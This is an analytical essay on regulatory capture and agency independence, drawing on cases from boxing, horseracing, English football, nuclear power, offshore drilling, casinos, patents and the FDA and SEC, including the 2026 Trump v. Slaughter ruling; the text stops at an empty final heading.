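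A bill now before Congress would let a single company, called a "unified boxing organization", handle promotion, rankings, titles and sanctioning (MMA News, 2026). The House of Representatives passed its version by voice vote on 24 March 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *Muhammad Ali American Boxing Revival Act of 2026*, 2026). Senators Ted Cruz and Jacky Rosen introduced a Senate version on 30 July, and it went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *Muhammad Ali American Boxing Revival Act of 2026*, 2026).

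The sponsors argue in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Rosen Introduce Muhammad Ali Boxing Bill* (2026) that boxing's fragmented business often prevents the best matches and leaves boxers with too few fights. Joining the new system would be voluntary, and traditional promoters could continue alongside it. Boxing Showtimes reports that the Senate version would also limit a boxer's first promotional contract to three years and later ones to six. TKO, the parent company of the Ultimate Fighting Championship, backs the proposal, but critics fear it would give companies such as Zuffa Boxing, TKO's boxing venture, too much control over boxers.

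A promoter that issues its own rankings can, without bribing anyone, favour boxers who accept its terms and lower the rank of those who don't. The House bill's sponsors reply that boxers can go elsewhere, but this protects them only if rival promoters offer comparable fights and pay. Boxing Insider's *From McCain to H.R. 4624* notes that the bill provides no federal commission or federal enforcement staff.

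### A board with a majority of outsiders

Congress took a different approach to horse racing in the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020, which recognised a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, as the national rule-maker on doping and racetrack safety for Thoroughbreds. Owners, trainers and jockeys must register with it to take part. The Federal Trade Commission, a public agency, reviews its rules. Courts have disagreed about whether the Constitution allows a private body to hold such powers.

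The authority's board has nine members. Five come from outside the horse industry, and the chair must be one of them. The other four represent parts of the industry, such as owners, trainers, racetracks and veterinarians, with at most one from each. The industry members cannot win a vote of the full board on their own, but they can if they vote together and one outsider joins them.

A nominating committee chose the authority's first board and recommends people for later vacancies. The committee's seven members come from business, sport and academia, and must also be independent of the industry. This prevents racetracks or owners from electing the directors they prefer, as baseball's owners elected Selig. But the authority's founding documents named the first committee, and the board fills later vacancies on the committee, so the people who wrote those documents may influence the board long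 after they have left.

The Act also bars several groups of people from the board:

- anyone with a financial interest in the racehorses the Act covers, or who provides goods or services to them;
- officials of industry organisations, and people who help to govern them or make their policy;
- employees and business associates of people in either group;
- immediate family members of people in either group.

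These bars apply to the industry seats as well as the independent ones. For example, a retired jockey could qualify, but an owner with horses in training could not. So the board can include people who know racing while excluding anyone who stands to gain directly from a decision. But a retired jockey may still see problems as the industry does, a kind of influence Carpenter and Moss call cultural capture.

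### England's football regulator

English football's leagues had long policed their own clubs' owners. The Football Governance Act 2025 created a public body, the Independent Football Regulator (IFR), to oversee clubs in the top five tiers of the men's game. Under the Act, each of these clubs must hold a licence. A club first gets a provisional licence, and to get a full one it must meet standards for its finances, its other resources and how it consults fans.

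The regulator also judges whether owners and directors are suitable. It considers their honesty, integrity and financial soundness, and directors must also be competent. Prospective owners have to show how they will run and fund the club, and the regulator checks whether their wealth comes from serious crime. It can force out an owner it finds unsuitable. Clubs fund the regulator through a levy but do not appoint its board.

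The Secretary of State for Culture, Media and Sport appoints the chair of England's Independent Football Regulator. Under the Football Governance Act 2025, whoever appoints a board member must be satisfied that the candidate has no conflict of interest, and board members must declare their interests. An earlier version of the bill would have required the regulator to consider the government's foreign and trade policy when judging new owners, which could have given ministers influence over a foreign state's purchase of a club. The government elected in 2024 dropped that requirement.

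### The appointment of David Kogan

The first appointment exposed a weakness in these arrangements. The government chose David Kogan, a media executive who had donated to the governing Labour Party. *The Appointment of the Chair of the Independent Football Regulator (IFR) 2024/25* (2025), the Commissioner for Public Appointments' inquiry report, describes how he was appointed.

Applications closed at noon on 16 May 2024, under the previous Conservative government. Later that day, the department's most senior civil servant called Kogan to ask why he had not applied, and the department extended the deadline for him. It said that this was ordinary practice and that one other person got an extension. Kogan withdrew in November 2024, after the change of government. A panel interviewed ten other candidates and found three suitable for appointment.

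The new Secretary of State, Lisa Nandy, met all three but appointed none. In March 2025 her special advisers, who are political appointees, suggested Kogan, and officials told her he had donated to Labour. The Prime Minister's office recommended reinstating his old application. On 17 April the panel interviewed him at 9am, and by 4.01pm Nandy's office had confirmed he was the government's preferred candidate.

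Kogan and his company had given £2,900 to Nandy's 2020 campaign for the Labour leadership, in two donations of £1,450. Nandy learned of the donations when she checked with her former campaign team on 6 May, the day before a parliamentary committee was due to question Kogan. He disclosed them at the hearing, along with a donation to Keir Starmer, who was by then Prime Minister and whose office had already cleared Kogan's selection. Nandy withdrew from the final decision on 12 May and left it to Stephanie Peacock, a junior minister in her department.

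The Commissioner for Public Appointments, Sir William Shawcross, found three breaches of the code that governs such appointments:

1. Nandy failed to declare and resolve her interest before she selected Kogan.
2. The panel did not discuss the donations with Kogan at his interview, because neither he nor anyone else had told it about them.
3. The department did not disclose his political activity when it announced his selection, although he and his company had given £33,410 to Labour and its candidates in the previous five years.

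Shawcross accepted that Nandy had not known about the donations when she chose Kogan, so he described her breach as unknowing. She and her department objected that his finding would require ministers to keep far more records. He replied that the records already existed and that her team had found them within hours of her asking. His answer seems fair, since officials had already warned her about Kogan's links to the party.

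The department confirmed Kogan as chair for a five-year term before the inquiry finished, according to City AM's *David Kogan*. Shawcross did not criticise Kogan's ability to do the job and made no finding on his suitability. Kogan nevertheless said that the inquiry had "accepted my suitability" and that he had ended all his connections with Labour, according to City AM's *Hire process for Kogan to Independent Football Regulator like ‘mafia appointment’*. Shawcross later called the process the worst he had seen in four years in his post, according to Markson (2025), *Football regulator appointment process was ‘worst ever’*.

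Nandy withdrew too late to affect the most important choice. She had already picked Kogan, who was not among the candidates the panel first recommended, and the government had announced his name. To reject him, Peacock would have had to overturn her superior's public decision.

The inquiry did not find that the donations had influenced anyone, or that Kogan had favoured a club or a minister. But Shawcross saw a risk that people would doubt the chair's independence from the Secretary of State. That doubt matters for licensing because a club or prospective owner who cannot influence the regulator's board may be able to lobby the minister who appoints it.

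The breaches concerned Kogan's ties to a political party, but he also had ties to the industry. He had advised the Premier League and the English Football League, which runs the three divisions below it, on selling their broadcasting rights. A rule like the horseracing authority's would exclude someone who still did such work, but probably not someone who had stopped.

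## Mandate, appointment and removal in public agencies

Unlike baseball's owners, who choose their commissioner, firms that need a public agency's approval usually do not choose its leaders. A president or minister appoints them, and legislators set the agency's mandate. Either decision can bias approvals toward industry, even if no firm has offered anyone a favour.

### The dual mandate

Suppose an agency must both promote nuclear power and regulate it, and one of its engineers wants another year of tests before a reactor opens. The delay would count against the agency's record on building reactors, so its head has a reason to overrule the engineer. Outsiders may also never hear about the disagreement, because it takes place inside one organisation.

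The usual solution for an agency that both promotes and regulates an industry is to split it in two. The promoter can still press for faster approvals, but only from outside, and refusing an approval no longer counts as a failure for the regulator's head. The regulator may then care too little about the harm done by delaying a safe product, so it helps to have someone else argue for the industry's benefits.

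### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies in the United States. It made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and licensing its reactors. The AEC's five members served fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The conflict affected the AEC's safety research, because the division that developed reactors also controlled the research budget. Its head thought existing reactors were safe enough and preferred to spend on a new type, the breeder. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water did not reach a model reactor core as it was expected to. The AEC issued interim standards for cooling systems in June 1971 and continued licensing plants under them.

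At long public hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the AEC's own regulatory staff and laboratories said they doubted the interim standards. The final standards were stricter. For example, they lowered the maximum allowed temperature of the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and got its own research office, while another agency took over reactor development and nuclear weapons. Congress made the split partly for safety, but after the 1973 oil embargo many politicians also wanted an agency that could develop new sources of energy faster.

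The split did not change attitudes at once, partly because much of the NRC's staff came from the AEC. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. Kemeny's commission also recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at will.

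### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected royalties and regulated drilling safety. Royalties and lease payments brought the government billions of dollars a year, so strict safety enforcement could slow a major source of public revenue.

In September 2008 the US Interior Department's Inspector General reported that nearly a third of the staff in one Minerals Management Service (MMS) royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. These staff sold oil and gas for the government and did not approve wells. A second report, in May 2010, found that inspectors at an MMS office in Louisiana had also taken gifts, mostly before 2007.

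By then the Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion, on 20 April 2010, killed 11 workers, and oil flowed for 87 days. The MMS had approved BP's exploration plan without a detailed environmental review of the well. It had also accepted a spill response plan that wrongly listed walruses among the Gulf's wildlife. Regulations required proof that the blowout preventer, the last device for sealing the well, could cut through the drill pipe, but the MMS engineer who approved the drilling permit later testified that he had not asked for it.

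The agency seems to have granted the approvals for this well because it lacked the expertise, and perhaps the will, to question what companies submitted. Nobody showed that it issued the permit in return for a gift.

In May 2010 the Secretary of the Interior ordered the Minerals Management Service to be split into three. One bureau took leasing, a second took safety and environmental enforcement, and a third office collected the revenue. All three reported to the same Secretary, who remained responsible for both offshore production and its safety. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau's reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

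### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials routinely moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry during their careers, so an official who delayed colleagues' plans by being strict about safety could expect to work for those colleagues later.

In February 2011 Japan's nuclear safety agency approved ten more years of operation for the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, which was about to turn 40. On 11 March an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the plant, and three reactors melted down. The more serious regulatory failure predated the approval. A parliamentary inquiry reported in July 2012 that the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulators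 had not made TEPCO fix this.

The inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident called it man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. In September 2012, Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority took over, attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. The law generally bars its staff from returning to offices that promote nuclear power, although it allowed exceptions for the first five years.

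This rule means staff cannot hope for promotion by the economy ministry, but it does not end their contact with the ministry. In December 2022 the authority acknowledged that its staff had met ministry officials seven times about letting reactors run longer, before the commissioners had taken up the question.

These three cases suggest that a dual mandate can cause trouble under different forms of political control. The AEC's members were protected from removal, while the MMS and the Japanese agency were part of departments run by politicians. All three cases are failures or near-failures, so they don't show how often a dual mandate leads to bad approvals.

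### Terms, boards, parties and removal

Even when an agency has a clear mandate, legislators may worry that whoever appoints its leaders will control them. American law has relied on four devices to limit that control, often together. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has all four on paper. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*.

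Staggered terms prevent a new president from replacing everyone at once. On a five-member commission with staggered seven-year terms, an average of just under three seats open during a four-year presidential term (4 × 5/7 ≈ 2.9). Seats also open when members resign. Fixed terms give officials time to learn the job, but a member who wants a second term still has a reason to please the president. An industry can also lobby over each vacancy, and a friendly appointee stays for years.

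A firm must win over three people on a five-member board, instead of one director. Members who lose the vote can publish their reasons. But a board offers less protection if the chair controls the staff and the agenda, or if all the members have spent their careers in the same industry.

Party balance helps mainly against political favours, because a member from the other party has a reason to expose an approval that rewards the president's donors. Balance does much less against an industry that gives money to both parties. The usual rule also only caps how many members can come from one party, so a president can comply by leaving the other party's seats empty.

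Removal protection lets an official refuse a powerful applicant and keep the job even if the applicant complains to the president. But it doesn't stop an official from favoring an applicant they hope to work for later, and it makes a biased official harder to remove.

### Barkow's case against relying on removal protection

The legal scholar Rachel Barkow notes in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that legislators often make agencies independent because they fear capture. But lawyers tend to define independence by the president's power over the agency, above all the power to dismiss its leaders. Barkow thinks this definition misses the main danger when one side of a dispute is much better organised than the other.

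She therefore looks for features that even out the pressure, such as where the agency's money comes from, what jobs its officials may hold before and after serving, and whether it can produce information that gets the public's attention. A commissioner who cannot be fired may still depend on an industry-friendly committee for a budget and on the industry's data for evidence.

The MMS fits her argument well, because removal protection for its director would not have stopped inspectors from accepting gifts or given engineers the expertise to question BP. The FDA also offers some support, because Carpenter and Moss include it among the agencies where they found capture far from complete, even though its commissioner has no such protection.

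In *Agency Hygiene*, the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley (2010) replies that Barkow doesn't settle what to do about an agency that industry has already captured. Congress could redesign the agency as she proposes, but experience suggests that the wait would be very long. Bagley argues that politicians need good information about the capture and the will to act on it. The MMS and Fukushima cases support his argument, since in both cases the government broke up the agency only after a disaster.

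Barkow's article does not discuss whether independent agencies are constitutional. A review on Jotwell, where legal scholars review recent work, calls that question tired. The Supreme Court answered much of it in 2026.

### What the court decided in Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of the neglect or misconduct that the statute required for removal. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld removal protection for FTC commissioners.

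In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the removal protection for FTC commissioners violates the separation of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. Officials who use that power must answer to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates and judges businesses, and sues them on behalf of the United States.

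The 1935 decision had rested on the idea that the FTC only assisted Congress and the courts. The majority kept only its observation that a body with no executive power need not fall under the rule, and overruled anything beyond that.

The opinion concerns only the FTC and does not define the limits of executive power. But it states that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. That seems to cover a body that can refuse a firm permission to sell a product or run a plant. CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports that more than two dozen multi-member agencies had similar protection from removal.

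The majority left three questions open:

- The Federal Reserve, the central bank, may be a special case because of its history.
- Judges on specialised federal courts such as the Tax Court may keep their protection.
- Some bodies that Congress creates may have no executive power at all. The opinion mentions powers to investigate and inform, which an earlier case had treated as help for Congress.

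The last of these could matter for approvals. Congress might still be able to limit the removal of members of a body that tests products and publishes the results, if someone else decides whether firms may sell them. Such a body could embarrass an official who ignored its findings, but it could not itself block the product.

The court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day. Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, stays in her post while her case continues. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrow ruling that the administration had not given Cook a chance to respond. The Congressional Research Service, in its briefing for legislators, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), interprets the ruling more broadly, as upholding removal protection for the board.

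### Which safeguards survive

Party balance, fixed terms and multi-member commissions remain in the statutes, but they depended on limits on the president's power to remove commissioners. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that a president can now get around party balance by firing every commissioner from the other party. The president can also cut short any fixed term, or fire members until only the chair is left. According to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the ruling effectively ends the requirement that the FTC be bipartisan.

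Custom may explain some of the independence that people credited to the law. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that the statutes for the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission contain no removal protection. Both agencies had still been independent in practice. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) hopes to revive such a custom for a proposed AI regulator through a public but unenforceable promise by the president.

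According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate can still reject nominees, and Congress can still split or reorganise agencies, take back powers it has given them, and set procedures that every agency must follow. Congress can also require a minimum number of members, or more than a bare majority of votes, before a board acts.

If a five-member licensing board needed four votes to approve anything and no party could hold more than three seats, a president who fired the two members from the other party would leave a board of three that could approve nothing. To get the board working again, the president would have to nominate someone from outside the president's own party who could win Senate confirmation.

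This works better for an approval body than for an agency that punishes misconduct. Applicants have to wait when an approval body cannot act, so they have a reason to press the president to fill the seats, whereas firms that break the rules benefit when an enforcement agency cannot act. But firms with safe products have to wait too, and the rule fails if the board has already delegated its approvals to staff or if a statute grants approval automatically after a deadline.

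Splitting an agency into a promoter and a regulator also remains lawful, but in the United States it may now achieve less. If the president can dismiss the heads of both, they again answer to the same superior, as the heads of the offshore bureaus did after 2010.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the decision does not settle whether the president may directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom an agency head appoints, and it may affect civil servants' job protection. For a firm with a pending application, the reviewer's job security could matter more than the commissioners'.

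### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

The White House had removed an NRC commissioner in this way a year before the ruling. On 13 June 2025 it told Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chair, that it was ending his service immediately, although his term ran until June 2029. Hanson said the president had dismissed him without cause and contrary to existing law.

Trump ended the Democratic majority on the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the fifth month of his term by dismissing one of its three Democrats. One commissioner's term ends each June, and the terms due to end in 2025 and 2026 belonged to Republicans. If everyone had served a full term, Trump could not have replaced a Democrat until mid-2027.

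Three weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the NRC to reorganise and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power along with safety. In 2024 Congress had already ordered the agency to adopt a new mission statement saying that licensing should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Both changes give the NRC's leaders more reason to treat a delay as a failure, though neither makes the agency a promoter of the industry as the AEC was.

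Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, resigned that summer. In January 2026 Trump made Ho Nieh, a new member, chairman. A separate order from February 2025 extended White House review of proposed rules to many independent agencies, as Gorsuch's opinion notes. Sotomayor named the NRC among the commissions now likely to become purely executive agencies, though the court has not ruled on the NRC.

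A commissioner who doubts an application now knows that the president can act on a complaint about it. None of this proves that the NRC has approved an unsafe reactor, and faster decisions may be better if the earlier delays added little to safety.

### Would industry fill the gap?

There is a serious argument that insulating an agency from elected officials makes capture worse. An agency outside the president's control still faces pressure from others. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* argued that independent agencies often answer more to Congress instead, and that voters can no longer tell whom to blame. Those who keep paying attention to such an agency are likely to be those with the most at stake, as in the classic theory of capture that Engstrom (2013) summarises. A president elected by the whole country has at least some reason to care about people who will never attend a hearing.

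The 1935 case shows how limits on removal can protect a commissioner with ties to industry. Gorsuch cites a historian's finding that William Humphrey had close ties to lumber companies in the north-west, which had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. President Roosevelt, who wanted someone more sympathetic to his policies, fired him without stating a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. The court held that the dismissal was unlawful, which meant that an elected president could not remove a commissioner with industry connections just to change the agency's policy. Kemeny's recommendation of a removable administrator for the NRC also supports allowing removal.

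But industry often gets its way through elected officials. The MMS and Japan's nuclear regulator both answered to ministers who wanted oil revenue or nuclear power. Gorsuch himself warned that a business out of favour with the White House may now face several agencies acting together. A president could use the same power to help a favoured business. In England, the Kogan appointment raised doubts about a regulator's independence from a minister, even though clubs had no say in choosing him.

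Independence from firms and independence from politicians are separate properties. Metzger (2011) argues in *Designing Agency Independence* that how to structure an independent agency depends on what it should be independent from. The law protected Humphrey from the president, but he had ties to an industry. An FDA commissioner is in the opposite position if strict rules prevent any financial tie to drug companies but the president can end the appointment at any time.

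Independence from firms and independence from politicians require different rules. Bans on taking gifts from firms or owning their shares, limits on working for them later, and enough money and expertise to check an applicant's evidence all protect an agency from firms. These rules don't reduce voters' control over the agency, and Congress can still require them after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Fixed terms and removal protection limit politicians' influence, which raises concerns about accountability. Published reasons, legislative hearings and court review can address part of that concern, because they let outsiders challenge a decision without giving anyone the power to dismiss the person who made it.

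The two sets of rules still depend on each other to some extent. A president who wants to help a particular firm can dismiss the official who enforces the gift rules, or appoint one who will not enforce them. Rules against industry influence therefore work best when courts, inspectors general with secure posts, or others outside the agency can also enforce them.

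## Officials' investments, recusals and later jobs

Rules on officials' personal interests are meant to ensure that nobody who judges an application gains by approving it. They range from making officials report their investments to banning them from working for an applicant for years after they leave office. Stricter rules remove more ways to profit, but they make it harder to recruit experts.

### What an official may own

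Suppose a drug reviewer owns $50,000 of shares in a company, and the shares will rise by 30% if its new drug is approved. The reviewer would then gain $15,000 from approval. The mildest rule, disclosure, requires the reviewer to report the shares but lets the reviewer keep them, so it helps only if someone reads the report and acts on it.

The main US federal statute on officials' financial conflicts of interest, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take a substantial part in a matter that affects their own finances. The same applies if the matter affects the finances of their spouse, their minor child or an organisation with which they are negotiating for a job. An official with such an interest normally has to withdraw from the decision, which is called recusal.

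Recusal removes the official's expertise along with the conflict. The doctors who know a disease best have often run trials for the companies that make drugs for it. If three members of a nine-person panel are specialists and two of them withdraw, only one of the remaining seven is a specialist.

An agency can keep such people by granting a waiver. Section 208 lets an official's superiors allow participation if they decide in advance that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. They can also allow an outside expert on an advisory committee to participate if they decide that the need for the expert outweighs the conflict. A waiver leaves in place the conflict that recusal would remove, and the people who grant it often want the committee to meet on time with enough specialists. Publishing the waiver at least lets others take the conflict into account when they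 read the expert's opinion.

Selling the shares, or divestment, removes the $15,000 gain and lets the reviewer stay on the case. But some interests are hard to give up, such as a spouse's job at the company or a research grant to the reviewer's university.

Some agencies ban such holdings altogether. A bill reproduced in the New Jersey Assembly's *Public Hearing on Assembly Bill 1081* (1980) barred the state's casino regulators from having any direct or indirect interest in an applicant or a licensed company while in office. It also prohibited them from gambling in the casinos they licensed, except as part of their duties. Section 208 would instead let officials keep their shares and recuse themselves from the decision. A ban makes more sense for a body that oversees a few large companies, because officials who owned shares in one of them would have to recuse themselves from much of the work.

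### Waiting periods

A separate federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 207, limits what officials may do after they leave government. They can generally take a job with a company they regulated, but they may never represent it before the government on a specific case they handled personally. Senior officials must also wait before lobbying their old agency about anything. Former officials can usually still advise the company behind the scenes.

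Under Justia's *2020 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2020), members of the state's Casino Control Commission may not work for an applicant or licensed company, or hold an interest in one, for four years after leaving. The period for the commission's employees is two years. The 2015 edition bars the commission from appointing or employing anyone who worked for a licensed casino in the previous three years.

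A waiting period reduces, but does not eliminate, the value of a future job as a reward. If a job is worth $500,000 to an official who discounts future income by 10% a year, a four-year delay reduces its present value to about $342,000 (500,000/1.1⁴). If the official also sees only an even chance that the company will keep its informal promise of the job, the value falls to about $171,000. Much of the protection may therefore come from that doubt.

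A company can easily evade these rules by making no offer until the waiting period ends. Section 208 requires recusal when job negotiations begin, but an official can act in the hope of a job without negotiating for one. A ban on working for applicants also needs to cover their law firms and consultants.

### The New Jersey casino case

New Jersey voters approved casinos for Atlantic City in 1976, and the state created the five-member Casino Control Commission a year later. Four of its members worked part-time, according to the commission's *A Brief History of the Casino Control Commission*. One of them, Kenneth MacDonald, was a car dealer who became vice-chairman.

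MacDonald resigned on 4 February 1980 because of Abscam, an FBI operation in which undercover agents claimed to represent a rich Arab sheik. Angelo Errichetti, a state senator and the mayor of Camden, had told the agents that MacDonald would need $100,000 for a casino licence, according to Time. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Abscam' fallout* reported that MacDonald admitted the supposed representatives had approached him but denied taking any money. Gulf State Journalism's *Mel Weinberg, Eric Holder, and the Horrors of Abscam*, a post on a personal blog, adds that prosecutors indicted MacDonald but he died before trial, leaving the allegation unproven, and that a Senate report concluded other people had split the money.

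Another commissioner, Albert Merck, told the Monitor that licensing itself "was not tainted", because the sheik did not exist and no real applicant was involved. The state decided to replace the commission anyway. A legislative committee held a hearing on the bill in March 1980. As introduced, the bill included several changes:

- All five commissioners would work full-time and could have no other job. Pay for ordinary members would rise from $18,000 to $60,000 a year.
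- Commissioners would have to withdraw from any matter in which they or their family had a financial interest that might reasonably impair their judgment.
- A commissioner who refused to testify about official conduct before a court, a grand jury or the state's investigation commission would lose the post.
- The governor could appoint a retired judge to replace a commissioner who had withdrawn from a case.

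The last change dealt with a problem with recusal. A casino licence needed four votes, so if one of the five commissioners withdrew, the other four all had to agree. If two withdrew, the commission could not grant a licence. A retired judge might know little about casinos, but would probably have less interest in a later job at one. The bill also ended an exception that let a simple majority grant a licence once a seat had been empty for more than 60 days.

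Attorney General John Degnan told the New Jersey Assembly that part-time commissioners could become virtual captives of their staff. He also said that part-time service tended to leave decisions to the one full-time member, and he wanted to avoid situations "where one member can be reached". Daniel O'Hern, the governor's counsel, admitted that nobody could guarantee that better-paid commissioners would be more honest than the existing ones.

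The alleged bribe was more than the $90,000 a part-time commissioner earned in five years. At the new salary, a commissioner would earn $300,000 in five years and so have more to lose. But gamblers wagered more than $251 million at Atlantic City's three open casinos in January 1980 alone. Judged by the no-deal condition, the higher salary was therefore a weak deterrent, and requiring four votes was probably a better safeguard.

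The bill became law that year, according to the New Jersey State Library's *Casino Control Commission--Full-time members--removal* (1980). A second act later in 1980 added restrictions on employment. The scandal led to rules mainly about investments and jobs, although the allegation against MacDonald concerned a cash payment, which was already illegal.

The new commission agreed to license Caesars and Bally's only if they removed certain executives, and in 1985 it refused Hilton a licence a few months before Hilton's casino was due to open. These decisions suggest that it was willing to defy large companies, but this account comes from the commission, and the old commission might have made the same decisions.

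Legislators later faced pressure to loosen the rules. A bill from the 1996–97 session, the New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 2292*, would have abolished the three-year bar on people from the industry and cut a four-year waiting period to two years. The three-year bar was still in the statutes in 2015, as was the four-year wait for commissioners in 2020.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

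The strongest evidence that future jobs affect approvals comes from patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied just over a million applications that the US Patent and Trademark Office decided between 2001 and 2015. Inventors usually hire a law firm to file for them, and many examiners later join such firms. Examiners who did so handled 7% of the applications.

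The office assigns applications more or less at random among examiners in a narrow technical field, so examiners can't easily pick applications from firms they favour, whether weak or strong. Tabakovic and Wollmann could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms. That matters because some examiners are more lenient than others and some firms file better applications.

Patent examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant an application if the firm that filed it later hired them. The average grant rate was 63%. The 8.5-point estimate comes from the comparison with the most controls and has a wide margin of error, from roughly 3 to 14 points.

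The difference alone does not prove that the prospect of a job caused the leniency. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the protection an examiner grants a firm as

*y* = θ*x* + η + ε,

where *x* is how much the examiner wants to work for the firm, and η and ε together are how much protection the examiner thinks the firm deserves. Capture means that θ is greater than zero. The difficulty is that η may be related to *x*. An examiner who admires a firm's work may approve more of its applications and also want to join it, even if θ is zero. They therefore looked for other signs that jobs mattered:

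- **Nearby firms.** Examiners also favoured firms that never hired them but had offices in the same ZIP code as the one that did. The difference was 5.0 points with the most controls. These firms were plausible alternative employers.
- **The job market.** The advantage for future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong private job growth and 7.4 points in weak years, when firms were hiring fewer people.
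- **Old colleges.** Examiners who later left tended to take jobs near where they had studied, and while still at the patent office they had granted more patents to firms in those areas. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern.

The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also seem to have been worse. They received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common though imperfect measure of quality. Examiners usually make applicants narrow their claims, which adds about 65 words to the shortest independent claim, but firms that later hired them had to add 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words.

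Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit bargain. An examiner may avoid annoying a firm shortly before asking it for a job. Many of the nearby firms that benefited never hired the examiner and may never have discussed a job, so a recusal rule that applies only once negotiations begin would not cover those cases.

### Votes and careers at the FDA

The FDA asks committees of outside experts to vote on some drugs, and Pham-Kanter (2014) compared members' votes with their current financial ties. Members with ties only to the company behind the drug were more likely to vote in its favour. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

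One explanation is that several ties partly cancel out, because a refusal hurts one of the expert's clients and helps another. Experts whom many companies want to hire can also risk displeasing one of them. But it is unclear from the votes whether the ties or the favourable opinions came first. The finding still suggests that counting a person's ties is a poor way to decide who must withdraw. An expert with a single tie to the applicant may be a greater concern than one with ties to five rival companies, although a committee full of experts with many ties could favour the industry as a whole.

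A committee member can also be tied to a company through an organisation. The FDA's advisory committees include patient and consumer representatives, some of whom are active in advocacy groups that drug companies help to fund. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) points out that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to those of its scientific advisers. A representative who owns no shares may still worry about their group losing company funding.

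Bien and Prasad (2016) followed FDA reviewers of cancer drugs and found that many of those who left went to work or consult for drug companies, so a reviewer can realistically hope for such a job. But the study traced careers and did not test whether those reviewers had been more lenient, so it is much weaker evidence of influence than the patent study. A reviewer's knowledge of cancer drugs is most useful to the companies that make them.

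### Securities lawyers who gain from being strict

Officials who want a job in industry may also try to impress employers by doing their current job well. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, which studied trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that enforces US securities law. Their "human capital" hypothesis is that lawyers pursue cases more aggressively to develop and show off their skills. Their "rent-seeking" hypothesis is that lawyers go easy on defendants to please the law firms they hope to join.

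*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) covers 336 SEC lawyers and 284 civil cases about false accounting from 1990 to 2007. The results mostly fit the human capital hypothesis, which holds that lawyers enforce harder to show their skill to future employers. There was also some evidence of rent-seeking, in which lawyers go easy to win those employers' favour. About a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, according to *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* in The New York Times. Tabakovic and Wollmann summarise the finding as showing that firms defending companies against the SEC hire its harsher prosecutors. They also cite studies of bank examiners that tended not to find capture.

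The SEC study had to infer both what lawyers hoped for and how strictly they behaved. Hayes's *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes”* (2015) examines how it measured the two. A harsh result in court may reflect a strong case as well as a tough lawyer. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), they are more concerned about the heads of the SEC's divisions, who may bring in cultural biases as they move through the revolving door.

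### Why the two results differ

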